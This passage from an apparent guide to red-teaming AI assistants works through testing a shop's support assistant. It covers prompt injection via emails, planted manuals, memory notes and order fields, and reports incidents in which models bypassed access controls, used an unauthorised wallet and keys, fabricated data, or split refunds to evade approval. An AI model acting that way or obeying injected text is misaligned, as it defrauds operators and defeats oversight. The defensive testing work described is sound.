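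Subject experts should join before testing starts if the team plans to look for harms beyond security. Sinha and colleagues suggest psychologists or sociologists to look for harm to people's mental or social wellbeing, and chemists or virologists to check whether the system gives help with weapons. For the shop, the relevant experts are its own support staff, who know which excuses fraudsters already use to get refunds. Given what happened with the therapy questionnaires, a team should also try its scenarios on ordinary users.

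Languages are harder to cover. The team should test every language in which the company serves customers, and a few in which it doesn't, since an attacker can write in any language the model understands. Machine translation will produce a rough version of an attack, but a native speaker is more likely to notice that a reply is insulting or that a polite phrase is a threat.

### Bounties and outside researchers

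Piao and colleagues found that companies disagree about which AI flaws deserve a reward, so the terms of a bug bounty need to be specific. The shop could pay for an improper refund or for access to another customer's details, and exclude rude replies and jailbreaks that affect only the person typing. It should ask researchers how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. It should also provide test accounts, or researchers will have to experiment on real ones.

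Sinha and colleagues recommend that organisations use bounties and research exemptions to legally protect people who test in good faith. A promise not to sue gives a researcher little protection if it covers only part of the system, so the shop should say plainly whether its model provider has agreed to such testing.

Microsoft has taken a different approach to finding outside expertise through its External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026. The alliance has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The labs choose their own research and owe Microsoft no particular results. Pistorius (2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If the other 16 labs each received that amount, the gifts totalled $450,000, slightly more than the price of two full assessments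 at the top of Forrester's range.

These gifts support research in general, and a lab that receives one may never test a Microsoft product. For direct testing, Microsoft is building a separate network of specialists in particular attacks, technical fields, languages and regions. It argues that no internal team can fully reproduce their knowledge. The announcement includes no findings from the alliance, so the alliance's value to a testing programme is still unknown. A smaller company can do something similar by paying a few native speakers for a day's work each.

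### The welfare of testers

Testers who check whether a system will produce violent or sexual material have to look at the output. Sinha and colleagues compare the risks to these testers with those content moderators face, and advise organisations to limit testers' exposure and provide recovery services.

Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. Testers relied on one another or kept quiet, and one said they had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Images and video were especially hard on testers. Automated filters could spare people some of this work, but one researcher pointed out that someone first has to label disturbing examples to train the filters.

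One participant described a company where men originally did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. After men complained or left, managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This is one woman's account of one workplace, but it shows how managers can come to expect certain staff to do this work without anyone having agreed to it.

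Fairly simple measures can reduce the harm. Managers can ask for volunteers, limit the hours anyone spends on such material, blur images until a tester needs to see them, and pay for counselling outside the company. Testers should be able to withdraw without giving a reason or damaging their careers. The shop's testers will mostly read text, but customers can attach photographs, and spending an afternoon playing a bereaved customer can also be upsetting.

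### Rules of engagement for the support assistant

Rules of engagement are an agreement between the team and the host, the organisation whose system the team attacks, so both take on duties. Sinha and colleagues list these duties in a table, summarised below.

| The host's duties | The testers' duties |
|---|---|
| Define the scope, the likely attackers, the priorities and the reports or demonstrations it wants | Advise on the rules from experience, then follow them and put the host's goals first |
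| Give reasonable legal protection to good-faith testing | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds |
| Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report vulnerabilities according to that policy |
| Decide who will coordinate disclosure with other affected parties, and keep the testers informed | Coordinate it if that is their job; otherwise, consider asking how it is going |

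For the shop's assistant, the agreement needs at least six clauses.

The shop creates fictional customers with mailboxes, order histories and payment details, and the testers attack only these. They do most of their work in a copy of the system with the same model version, system prompt and tools, connected to a dummy payment service. Testers list every malicious document or memory note they plant and delete them all at the end, because an instruction left in the live knowledge base could affect real customers weeks later.

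A successful attack on the live system might expose real customer data, such as an address, so testers should try to extract fake records that the shop has planted for the purpose. If real data appears anyway, they stop, keep only what they need to prove the flaw, and tell the shop's privacy lead the same day.

**Spending limits.** The payment service caps each refund at $100 but not the number of refunds, so any live test needs a total limit, say $500, and a way to reverse the payments. Model calls also cost money. Trying 200 variations of an attack 50 times each would take 30,000 calls at three calls per email, as with the cracked kettle, and might slow down service to real customers.

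**Third-party model terms.** The shop can authorise attacks on its own software, but every test email also goes to the model provider. Sinha and colleagues note that leading providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research. The shop should read its contract and get written permission for any test the contract doesn't clearly allow. Using a separate provider account for testing is sensible because the live assistant may keep working if the provider suspends that account.

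Testing stops if a real customer receives a message, spending passes the limit, illegal material appears, or someone finds signs of a real intruder. Each side names a person who can call a halt at any hour. Anyone who stops the work should have to explain why in writing, and embarrassing results should not be an acceptable reason. This guards against the kind of order that ended the weather test.

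**Disclosure.** The testers report an urgent finding to the product team within a day and everything else in the final report. If a flaw lies in the provider's model or in someone else's software, the agreement names who will report it to the maker of that model or software. The agreement also sets a date after which hired testers may publish their findings. Sinha and colleagues expect that weaknesses without a complete fix may need longer timelines and coordination among more parties.

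### Legal privilege and the paper trail

Good testing leaves a record of what a company knew about its product's flaws. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. A report of a flaw is especially damaging if the company can't show that it acted on the report. Some lawyers therefore try to shield these reports with attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice.

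Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain that most US courts decide whether a communication is privileged by asking whether its main purpose was legal or commercial. A test for discrimination by a hiring system, run at a lawyer's direction to inform advice on employment law, has a fair chance of being protected, while a general check of how well the system works has a much lower chance. They recommend separate legal and business tracks with different testers, and cite a lawsuit over a data breach at the retailer Target, in which this separation helped protect the lawyers' investigation.

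Legal privilege restricts how a company can share its test findings. The advice is that only employees who need the legal findings should see them, and that even a summary for a regulator might forfeit protection for related documents. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, since opposing lawyers can still question employees about what the system does. A company that put all its testing under privilege would undermine its own programme, because developers can't repair a flaw that nobody tells them about.

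Courts have also reached different results. In October 2025 a federal court in New York considered a spreadsheet of test prompts and outputs that OpenAI had withheld in a copyright case. OpenAI said that employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance. As Favro recounts in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, the court found that the spreadsheet, which carried no confidentiality label or comments from lawyers, was a business document. The court also individually judged the messages in a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up for legal advice.

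In February 2026, a judge in the OpenAI litigation overturned an order requiring the company to hand over messages with lawyers about the deletion of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026). That decision concerned different material and did not change the spreadsheet ruling.

Courts have been more willing to protect tests that lawyers run for a lawsuit, under a related rule covering "work product", meaning material prepared for litigation. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* that protected investigation prompts because they revealed the lawyers' thinking. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, the court in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* made the plaintiffs disclose the prompts and outputs behind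 the results they cited in their complaint, but protected their other tests.

Having a law firm commission a report does not guarantee that it will be legally privileged. PubKGroup's *Breach Report In Capitol One Litigation Not Privileged* describes a ruling on a report that the security company Mandiant wrote about a data breach at the bank Capital One. Outside lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court ordered its release because it differed little from a routine security investigation. The team's regular tests would be at least as routine, so its testers should write every report on the assumption that a court may read it. They should describe only what they observed, avoid guessing about blame, and record what the product team did in response.

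Keeping thin records also carries a risk. On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI systems did and of people's instructions, decisions and warnings. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memorandum creates no new legal duties and prescribes no particular way of keeping records. But a company under investigation may now find it harder to explain why its testers wrote so little down.

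## Deciding what to test first

An organisation with many AI systems needs a reliable list of them to decide which to test, but few have one. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells security testing, 67% of security chiefs reported limited visibility into where and how AI runs in their organisations. The other 33% still expected to find unapproved AI.

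### Finding the systems

Approved systems are fairly easy to list. The team can ask each department, go through purchase records and search the company's source code for calls to model providers. It should also ask existing software suppliers what AI features they have added, since an update can put an AI assistant into a program that the company approved years ago.

Unapproved AI, often called shadow AI, is harder to find. In Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*, Joe Brinkley of Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, explains that ordinary inventories miss it because they list managed servers and company-owned network addresses. Unapproved AI usually gets in through a browser extension or a script that sends data to an outside model, and both look like normal web browsing to a network scanner. Brinkley recommends searching web traffic for requests to AI services,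 checking staff computers for unvetted browser plug-ins, and reading DNS logs, which record the site names that computers look up. An amnesty probably helps too, because people who expect punishment will hide their tools more carefully.

In a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners, 19% said their organisation had confirmed an AI security incident. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* attributes 44% of those incidents to employees' unapproved use of AI.

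The figure is weak evidence that unapproved AI is the leading cause of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* lists the other leading causes as tampering with data or models (41%), careless handling of a model's output (41%), suppliers' vulnerabilities (35%) and prompt injection (34%). The five shares add up to 195%, so some respondents must have named more than one cause. The 19% of 455 respondents who reported an incident number only about 86. If the shares refer to them, roughly 38 named unapproved AI and 35 named tampering, a gap too small to rank one above the other. According to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, another 18% were unsure whether they had had an incident and 19% preferred not to answer. The survey does support the more modest conclusion that unapproved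 AI turns up in a large share of the incidents companies know about.

Much of employees' unapproved AI use isn't a target for the AI red team. Cobalt's typical case is a marketing manager who pastes financial data into a public chatbot to get a summary. The company has no right to attack that chatbot, and a test would not get the data back. Instead, the company needs to offer an approved alternative or block the site. But if an employee has built a system and connected it to company data, that system should be on the list of things to test.

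### What to record about each system

For each system, the inventory needs at least five facts: the data it can reach, the actions it can take without a person's approval, the outside text that can enter its input, the people who use it, and the supplier of the model. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, which sells identity management, covers only where a company's agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. It omits the source of incoming text, which a tester needs to know to plan for prompt injection.

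The entry on data should include any access that a supplier holds on the company's behalf. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites the Salesloft Drift incident of 2025, in which attackers used a chatbot's stolen access tokens to get into customers' Salesforce systems. An access token lets one program use another without a password, so an attacker who steals one doesn't need to trick the chatbot. A company that had listed Drift as "website chatbot, answers sales questions" would have badly underestimated its risk.

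### How few tests a team can run

A company with four testers, each available for 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, has 176 tester-weeks a year. If it devotes 60% of that time to engagements and the rest to retests, tools, advice to developers and meetings, it has about 106 tester-weeks for engagements. An engagement that occupies two people for three weeks uses six of those, so the team can complete about 17 a year.

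If the inventory lists 60 systems, testing each one once would take three and a half years, and most of them would change several times in that period. Shortening every engagement to two weeks would make the tests shallower and still allow only about 26 a year. So the team has to rank its systems, and some will go a long time without a full test.

### A simple ranking rule

A workable rule needs only two scores, which the team can take almost directly from the inventory. The outside-text score is 1 if only the company's own staff and data supply the input, 2 if known outsiders such as suppliers contribute, and 3 if anyone can. The damage score rates the worst thing the system could do before a person steps in. It is 1 for a mistake that is easy to correct, 2 for a limited loss or harm to a few people, and 3 for heavy losses or exposure of many people's private data. Multiplying the two scores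 gives a number from 1 to 9.

Suppose the online shop's inventory has turned up two systems besides the support assistant. The marketing department uses one to write product descriptions. Someone in finance built the other, without asking anybody, to answer questions about sales.

| | Support assistant | Description writer | Sales analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can reach | Every customer's record, internal notes | Product catalogue | Stock, prices and sales figures, with no text from customers |
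| Actions without approval | Sends emails, refunds up to $100 each | Publishes descriptions on the shop's website | Writes and runs code that can change any price or stock level |
| Outside text | Anyone's email | Suppliers' data sheets | None |
| Users | All customers | Six marketing staff | Three finance staff |
| Model supplier | The shop's usual provider | The same provider | A second provider, through an employee's personal account |
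| Outside text × damage | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The support assistant clearly comes first. The description writer might publish a false safety claim from a supplier's data sheet, but only on one product page at a time. The sales analyst could do far more harm, but outsiders have no obvious way to make it do so.

The scoring is crude, so the difference between a 4 and a 3 means little. The testers should set the scores themselves, since a product team that wants to avoid a test has a reason to describe its system as harmless. They should rescore a system whenever it gains a new tool or a new source of text. It would also be sensible to keep two of the 17 places for systems drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, because serious flaws in those systems would show that the scores are wrong.

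### Working backwards from the harm

Once a system reaches the top of the list, the team still has to choose what to try on it. Threat modelling means working out in advance who might cause harm through a system, how, and with what result. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scheme that Microsoft's testers use, which has five parts:

- The system is the whole product or model under test.
- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
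- Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and techniques are the methods used at each stage. The testers also write down the procedure, meaning the exact steps that reproduce the attack.
- The weakness is whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
- The impact is the harm that follows.

In one operation, Microsoft tested whether a leading LLM could run telephone scams. The testers jailbroke the model into accepting a scammer's goal, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. They recorded the actor as a scammer, the weakness as insufficient safety training, and the impact as a victim's loss of money or identity. The victim of such a scam has not chosen to use the model, so a team that listed only attacks on the model's owner would have missed this risk.

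Impact is the last part of the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start there and work backwards to the paths that lead to it. They find it helpful to ask what the system can do and where people will use it. The same LLM might help one customer write stories and summarise patient records for another, and a mistake in a patient summary is much more dangerous than one in a story. Testers can also skip encoded attacks on a small model that can't read them.

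For the shop, the team could start from one impact, a stranger receiving a customer's home address, and work backwards. The stranger gets the address in an email from the assistant. To write that email, the model must have had the customer's record in its input, so it must have called the order lookup. Some earlier text in its input must have led it to make that call, and that text probably came from the stranger's email, a document in the knowledge base, or a note in memory. This gives the team three routes to test. All three pass through the lookup, which opens any customer's record no matter who is asking.

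Starting from a list of known attacks would more likely have produced a trivial finding, such as that the assistant can be made to talk like a pirate.

### Where the techniques come from

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two public catalogues of attackers' methods. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computers, networks and accounts, while *ATLAS* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems. Both group techniques under tactics, and 14 of the 16 tactics in *ATLAS* correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access (gaining some ability to query or inspect a model) and AI attack staging (preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by training a copy to practise on).

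MITRE's two catalogues of attack techniques, ATLAS and ATT&CK, together hold far more than anyone could try in three weeks. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release of ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for business systems in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK, including new ones that involve AI. The CyberDefenders guide suggests going through the ATLAS tactics one by one and asking what an attacker could do with the access the system offers.

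ATLAS grades each technique by maturity, which helps in choosing what to test first. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones have worked against realistic systems, and "realized" ones have been used in real attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts the catalogue by this grade. It also reports that MITRE now publishes a new release every month, so a threat model should state which release it used.

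Real attackers' habits are another guide. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and others, which examined 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled an AI phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo, whereas academic research concentrates on attacks that calculate the best input mathematically. Microsoft's testers have found that basic methods often work as well as the mathematical ones, which are expensive and usually require full access to the model. The shop's provider doesn't give outsiders that access, so the shop's testers can leave those methods out.

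A catalogue of known techniques is a poor guide to attacks nobody has tried. It works best at the end, when the team has worked backwards from each impact and can go through the catalogue's tactics to check for routes it missed.

### The support assistant's threat model

The system here is the whole assistant, and each row of the table starts from an impact.

| Impact | Actor | Route | Weakness |
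|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays refunds that it doesn't owe | A fraudster with several email accounts | Instructions in an email lead the model to call the refund tool repeatedly, for less than $100 each time | The returns policy exists only in the system prompt, and nothing limits the number of refunds |
| A stranger learns a customer's address | Someone looking for a former partner | An email in the customer's name leads the model to look up an order and send the details | The lookup opens every record, and no software checks who sent the email |
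| Customers receive a link to a fake payment page | A dishonest supplier | Text planted in a product manual enters the knowledge base, and a search later puts it into the model's input | Staff add manuals without checking them for instructions |
| Refunds continue after the shop has blocked the original email | The same fraudster | An email leads the model to save a note that staff have approved future claims | The assistant rereads its own notes as reliable |
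| An intruder reaches the shop's internal network | A hacker with no interest in the model | A malicious attachment exploits the program that opens it | That program is out of date |
| A customer suffers burns | A customer with a cracked kettle and no bad intent | The customer asks whether the kettle is safe to use until the refund arrives, the search returns a passage on descaling, and the model says yes | A search by meaning always returns something, and no rule passes safety questions to a person |

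ATLAS has entries for most of the malicious routes. The emails and the planted manual use prompt injection (AML.T0051). The unearned refunds also involve AML.T0053, in which an attacker uses an agent to reach tools that the attacker can't use directly. If the assistant sends the address out in an email, the technique is AML.T0086, data theft through an agent's tools. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists AML.T0086 as realized but AML.T0053 as only demonstrated. The false note in memory belongs under the persistence tactic, which covers ways to keep a foothold. For the attachment, the team can use T1190 from ATT&CK, exploitation of a public-facing application, as Microsoft's testers did for their malicious video playlist.

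Neither catalogue has an entry for the customer with the kettle, because both describe adversaries. Such cases can fit awkwardly. Microsoft recorded the tactic as "Defense Evasion" for an operation in which testers played users in distress, although a grieving person isn't trying to evade anything. For harmless users, the shop would do better to leave the technique blank and describe the situation in plain words. Otherwise, a team that plans its tests by technique number may drop the row for a situation that could end in an injury.

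The team has only three weeks, so it should test the refunds and the address first. Any stranger can attempt either attack from launch day, and only the model's behaviour can prevent it from succeeding. Testing the kettle question requires no attack skills, so a support employee can write twenty similar questions in an afternoon. A conventional tester can examine the attachment software at the same time.

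### The Instagram account takeovers

A threat model rests on guesses about what is likely, and real incidents can correct them. The closest public match to the shop's assistant is a support tool that Meta ran for Instagram users who had lost access to their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask the AI-assisted tool to email them a link for resetting their password. The system did not check that the email address was the one on the account, so anyone could name someone else's account, give their own address and receive the link.

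Meta launched the assistant in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, citing a filing in Maine, reports that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May, more than six weeks later. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* puts the number of people potentially affected at 20,225. The number may be lower, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. Meta switched the tool off on 31 May and cancelled the outstanding links.

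Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker tells Meta's assistant to link an account to a new email address. It quotes a researcher who compares this to talking a human support agent into granting access, while Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and the bug was in separate code. Meta has an interest in defending its AI, but its explanation fits the video. The attacker didn't need to trick the model into breaking a rule, because no software behind it enforced one. The hackers said the method failed on accounts with a second login step, which was a check outside the conversation.

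Given this case, the shop should move the row about the customer's address above the refunds and start with a simple test. A tester writes from an unknown address, asks politely about someone else's order, and sees whether any software compares the sender with the customer. Testers who began with elaborate jailbreaks could spend days on the model before noticing that this check didn't exist. Because the abuse began soon after launch, the team should also hold back several of its 17 places for new systems. If it fills them all in January, it will have none left for an assistant that launches in March.

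### Agents that overstep without an attacker

OpenAI has published cases in which its models took unauthorised actions with no attacker involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 by mid-October 2026. In one, a government website refused a request from a model working on a research task. The model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning, but it went ahead. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and paid from it to finish its task. That happened in June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

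An ordinary request can lead a model to act without permission. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary of a case that began with a question about the names of large lakes. The model found the right answer by running code, but its instructions called for a citation from a browser, so it uploaded a file to the internet to cite, without asking the user. Another model, asked for earnings figures in a California county, found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source.

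A company can't use these reports to estimate how often its own agents will do this. OpenAI warns that they don't reflect how common the behaviour is, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes, and many of them concern models in training or testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and believes most of them happened during real use. But 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from OpenAI, so a team that ranked model suppliers by published incidents would mostly penalise the companies that publish them.

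The ranking rule still has a flaw. The sales analyst scored 1 for outside text because no outsider can write to it, yet it can write its own code and change every price in the shop. If an employee asks it to make two sales reports agree, it could change the figures in the database to match. A better rule would give any system that can run code or use the open internet at least 2 for the first score, whoever writes to it. The analyst would then score 2 × 3 = 6 and rank above the description writer. Because nobody approved the analyst, the shop should also remove its permission to change records while it waits to be tested.

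The support assistant's threat model also gains a row for split refunds that bypass staff approval. Suppose an honest customer is owed $180 for a broken coffee machine, and the payment service sends the request to a member of staff because it is over the $100 limit. The model, still trying to resolve the complaint, issues two refunds of $90. The customer gets the right amount and has no reason to complain, so the shop may never notice that its approval rule no longer works. A tester can check for this by submitting a valid claim above $100, without any malicious text, and looking at which tools the assistant calls next.

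## One test engagement from scoping to report

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides a test of a generative AI system into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase of the draft in July. The table applies the phases to a three-week test of the shop's support assistant by two people. The day counts and the shop's test results are illustrative.

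| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The threat model, the model provider's terms | Rules of engagement, a definition of success for each attack | 2 |
| Reconnaissance | Test accounts, system diagrams, the system prompt | A description of the model, its tools and its filters | 1 |
| Attack surface mapping | That description, catalogues such as ATLAS | A map of every route by which text reaches the model, and a test plan | 2 |
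| Exploitation | The test plan | Working attacks, with counts of attempts and successes | 4 |
| Persistence | The working attacks | A list of those that outlast a conversation or gain new powers | 2 |
| Impact assessment | The working attacks, facts about payments and records | A consequence and a severity for each attack | 1 |
| Reporting | Logs, counts and severities | Findings that a developer can reproduce | 2 |
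| Remediation | The findings | Stored tests, detection rules, a system free of test material | 1 |

### Three guides to the same job

OWASP's 2025 guide sorts the work by part of the system instead of by time. Testers examine the model for weaknesses such as bias, then the implementation (the prompts, filters and guardrails around the model), then the wider system with its storage and connections, and finally runtime behaviour, meaning how people or other agents might manipulate the system during live use. OWASP called the guide a primer and planned later papers on practical procedures. The four areas still make a good checklist for a team that follows the manual, because the team can easily spend all four days of exploitation on the model alone.

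The Japan AI Safety Institute divides a test engagement into three processes of five steps each: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting and improvement. It covers organisational matters in more detail than NeuralTrust's summary of the manual, with steps for management's decision to test, the budget and contracts with outside testers.

All three guides start with scope, cover the whole system and provide for more testing after repairs. The manual devotes a phase to whether an attack outlasts the conversation in which it began. None of the 15 steps in the Japanese guide covers this, and none of the four areas in OWASP's 2025 guide deals specifically with it. The manual has no separate phase for cleaning up after a test, but the Japanese guide has a step for it. The Japanese guide also tells the organisation to dissolve the red team once management has approved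 an improvement plan. That suits a one-off project, but a standing programme would lose the people who know the system best.

Like the attack catalogues, the manual's sequence has no obvious step that covers cases like the customer with the cracked kettle. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP's 2025 guide recommends testing from the affected user's perspective as well as the attacker's. The Japanese guide calls for scenarios in which users come across harmful information by accident. A team that follows the manual should add such cases to its test plan separately.

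### Planning

The testers already have the threat model, so their main task in the first two days is to define a successful attack. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. The paper was written for Scale AI, which sells testing, and covers models that help hackers, but the shop needs the same agreement. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle might well get a refund from an honest human employee. If the testers count such a refund as a successful prompt injection, the product team will rightly object.

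The two sides therefore agree that a hidden-text attack succeeds when the payment service accepts a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow. They also agree to pair every email that has hidden text with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. If the emails without hidden text get refunds just as often, the hidden text isn't the cause.

Under the Japanese guide, testers also choose how far to take each attack. They can show that it might work, gather evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. For the program that opens attachments, it may be enough to show that the installed version has a known flaw. Testing refunds requires the full attack, because nobody can predict how often the model will follow its system prompt just by reading the prompt.

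Planning often goes wrong because teams rush it. If a team waits until the third week to define success, it will have to negotiate with people who already know which definition suits them.

### What each level of access reveals

In a black-box test, the testers start with no inside knowledge, as an outside attacker would. In a white-box test, they get the design and internal details. Anything in between is grey-box. The Japanese guide says one test can combine all of these, and that a commercial model usually allows only black-box testing. At the shop, the testers can get the internal details of everything around the model, but not of the model itself.

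| Access | What it adds | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email account | What a stranger can do on launch day | Why an attempt failed, since the filter, the model or the payment service may have stopped it |
| A staff account | What a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password could plant in the help articles | The code and the model's full input |
| The system prompt | Which rules exist only as sentences | Whether the model follows them |
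| Source code | Missing checks, such as the order lookup that never compares the sender with the customer | How the model will behave |
| Logs | Every tool call, including failed ones, and every decision by the filter | Routes that nobody has tried |

A serious attack sometimes requires only an outside user's account. Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us*, written by a team that sells such tests, reports that testers took lasting control of the server behind a consumer assistant using only its ordinary chat window.

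The pure black-box test that some clients prefer is less realistic than it looks, because a fraudster can probe the shop for months, while the testers have three weeks and would waste much of that time guessing at the system prompt. They do better to spend the first day as outsiders, to see what a stranger can learn, and then work with full access. Each finding should state the least access an attacker would need, because an attack that requires having read the source code is less urgent than one that any customer could stumble on.

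The logs are the easiest item to forget, and testers can't count successful attacks accurately without them. An assistant may write "I have refunded your $90" without having called the refund tool. It may also issue the refund and then send a reply that refuses it. Testers who judge success from the reply would get both cases wrong.

### Reconnaissance and mapping

NeuralTrust's example of reconnaissance is inferring a system's model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. The shop's testers can ask the product team instead and use the time to gather the details listed in the Japanese guide, including system and network diagrams, the provider's limits on the number of requests, existing defences, and a list of software components with their versions. They should also ask the assistant, from an outside account, what it can do, because an attacker who learns about its refund tool will know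 what to target.

The testers use this information to map the system's trust boundaries, the points where text or data passes from a less trusted source to a part of the system that relies on it. They follow an ordinary email through the logs and write down everything that enters the model's input along the way.

Suppose this turns up something the threat model missed. Each order record contains the delivery instructions the customer typed at checkout, such as "leave with the neighbour". When the assistant looks up an order, that text goes into the model's input. The classifier checks only incoming emails, so a customer could put an instruction for the model in the delivery field without the classifier checking it.

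This route wouldn't appear on most diagrams, because developers draw systems and leave out the free-text fields. Maps are also often poor because they rely on an old diagram. Following one real message through the system takes an hour or two and shows the system as it is now.

For each route, the Japanese guide suggests testing whether malicious text can get past the input checks or into a source that the model reads, whether the model then produces the harmful output, and whether that output gets past the later checks and causes damage. For the hidden-text email, the testers find out whether the mail software and the classifier let the text through, whether the model requests a refund, and whether the payment service pays it. A developer who knows where each attempt stopped can also see which defences failed to stop it.

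### Exploitation

Running every known attack against every route would take far longer than four days. In the Japanese guide, testers first try a wide range of attack types on the model alone, often with automated tools, to find out which ones it is vulnerable to. They then write attacks for this particular system, working backwards from the output that would do damage. Finally, they run those attacks against the whole system and adjust them based on the responses.

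Automated scans often report successes that aren't real, so the guide recommends that an expert check them by hand. It also says that prompt scans alone can't assess an attack on the whole system. For example, a model can fail a scan by agreeing to talk like a pirate, even though this doesn't put the shop's money at risk.

At the shop, the testers write ten versions of an email with hidden text and send each one ten times. The classifier blocks four versions every time. Five reach the model and have no effect. The last version leads to a refund in one of its ten attempts.

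The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), an annex to the main guide, recommends repeating the same attack several times.

The testers now send the tenth version another 100 times, and the payment service pays six refunds. They report six in 100 and leave out the first ten attempts. They had picked this version because it had succeeded once, so including that success would slightly overstate the attack's success rate. The twin without hidden text gets no refunds in 100 attempts.

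OWASP's 2025 guide raises the problem of telling a successful attack from ordinary variation in a model that is usually right. The twin solves much of that problem. If the plain email had also led to six refunds, the shop would still have a fault to fix, but it would be a badly applied returns policy, not a successful attack.

### The copy and the live assistant

So far, the testers have worked in the copy of the system, which has a dummy payment service. Because the copy differs from the live assistant, some attacks can succeed in only one of them.

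- **Mail handling.** The testers put their emails straight into the copy's mailbox. The live mail server may reject them as spam or strip out hidden text.
- **Retrieval.** A planted manual may come top in a search of 50 test documents and never appear among 5,000 real ones. The reverse can also happen if the real collection covers a topic that the copy lacks.
- **Memory.** Fictional customers have no history, while a regular customer may have years of notes that change how the model responds.
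- **Payments.** The dummy service accepts any valid request, but the real one may have fraud checks, delays and errors. A model that gets no answer from the payment service might try again and pay twice.
- **People.** Nobody watches the copy, so it can't show whether staff would notice an attack.

The shop's copy of the assistant can use the same model as the real one. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* argues that testers can't reproduce a model's behaviour from its configuration alone, so they need its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training pipeline or a live connection to it. The shop's copy has a live connection because it sends its text to the same provider as the real assistant, and the rules of engagement already require the same version of the model.

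Replacing the model with a cheaper one would be a mistake. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 prompts about hacking to several models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. These figures come from a testing vendor and concern misuse, not prompt injection. Still, with a gap that large, testers can learn little about one model from another's results.

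The Japanese guide also lists the dangers of testing the live system. The extra load can slow it down, and if the system learns from its users, hostile inputs may damage it permanently. The guide suggests that testers ask for some alerts to be switched off during a test. It also recommends recording in the report whether the operators detected a successful attack, which they are unlikely to do with those alerts off. The shop can keep its alerts on and tell one senior person about the test, so that this person can prevent a real emergency response.

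After testing on the copy, the testers repeat their best attacks on the live assistant. They send the hidden-text email from 50 fictional customers, each with one past order, and stop if refunds reach the agreed limit of $500. If the attack works about 6% of the time, 50 emails have roughly a 95% chance of getting at least one refund. The live assistant issues two refunds, worth $180 in total, and nobody at the shop notices until the testers report them.

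### Persistence

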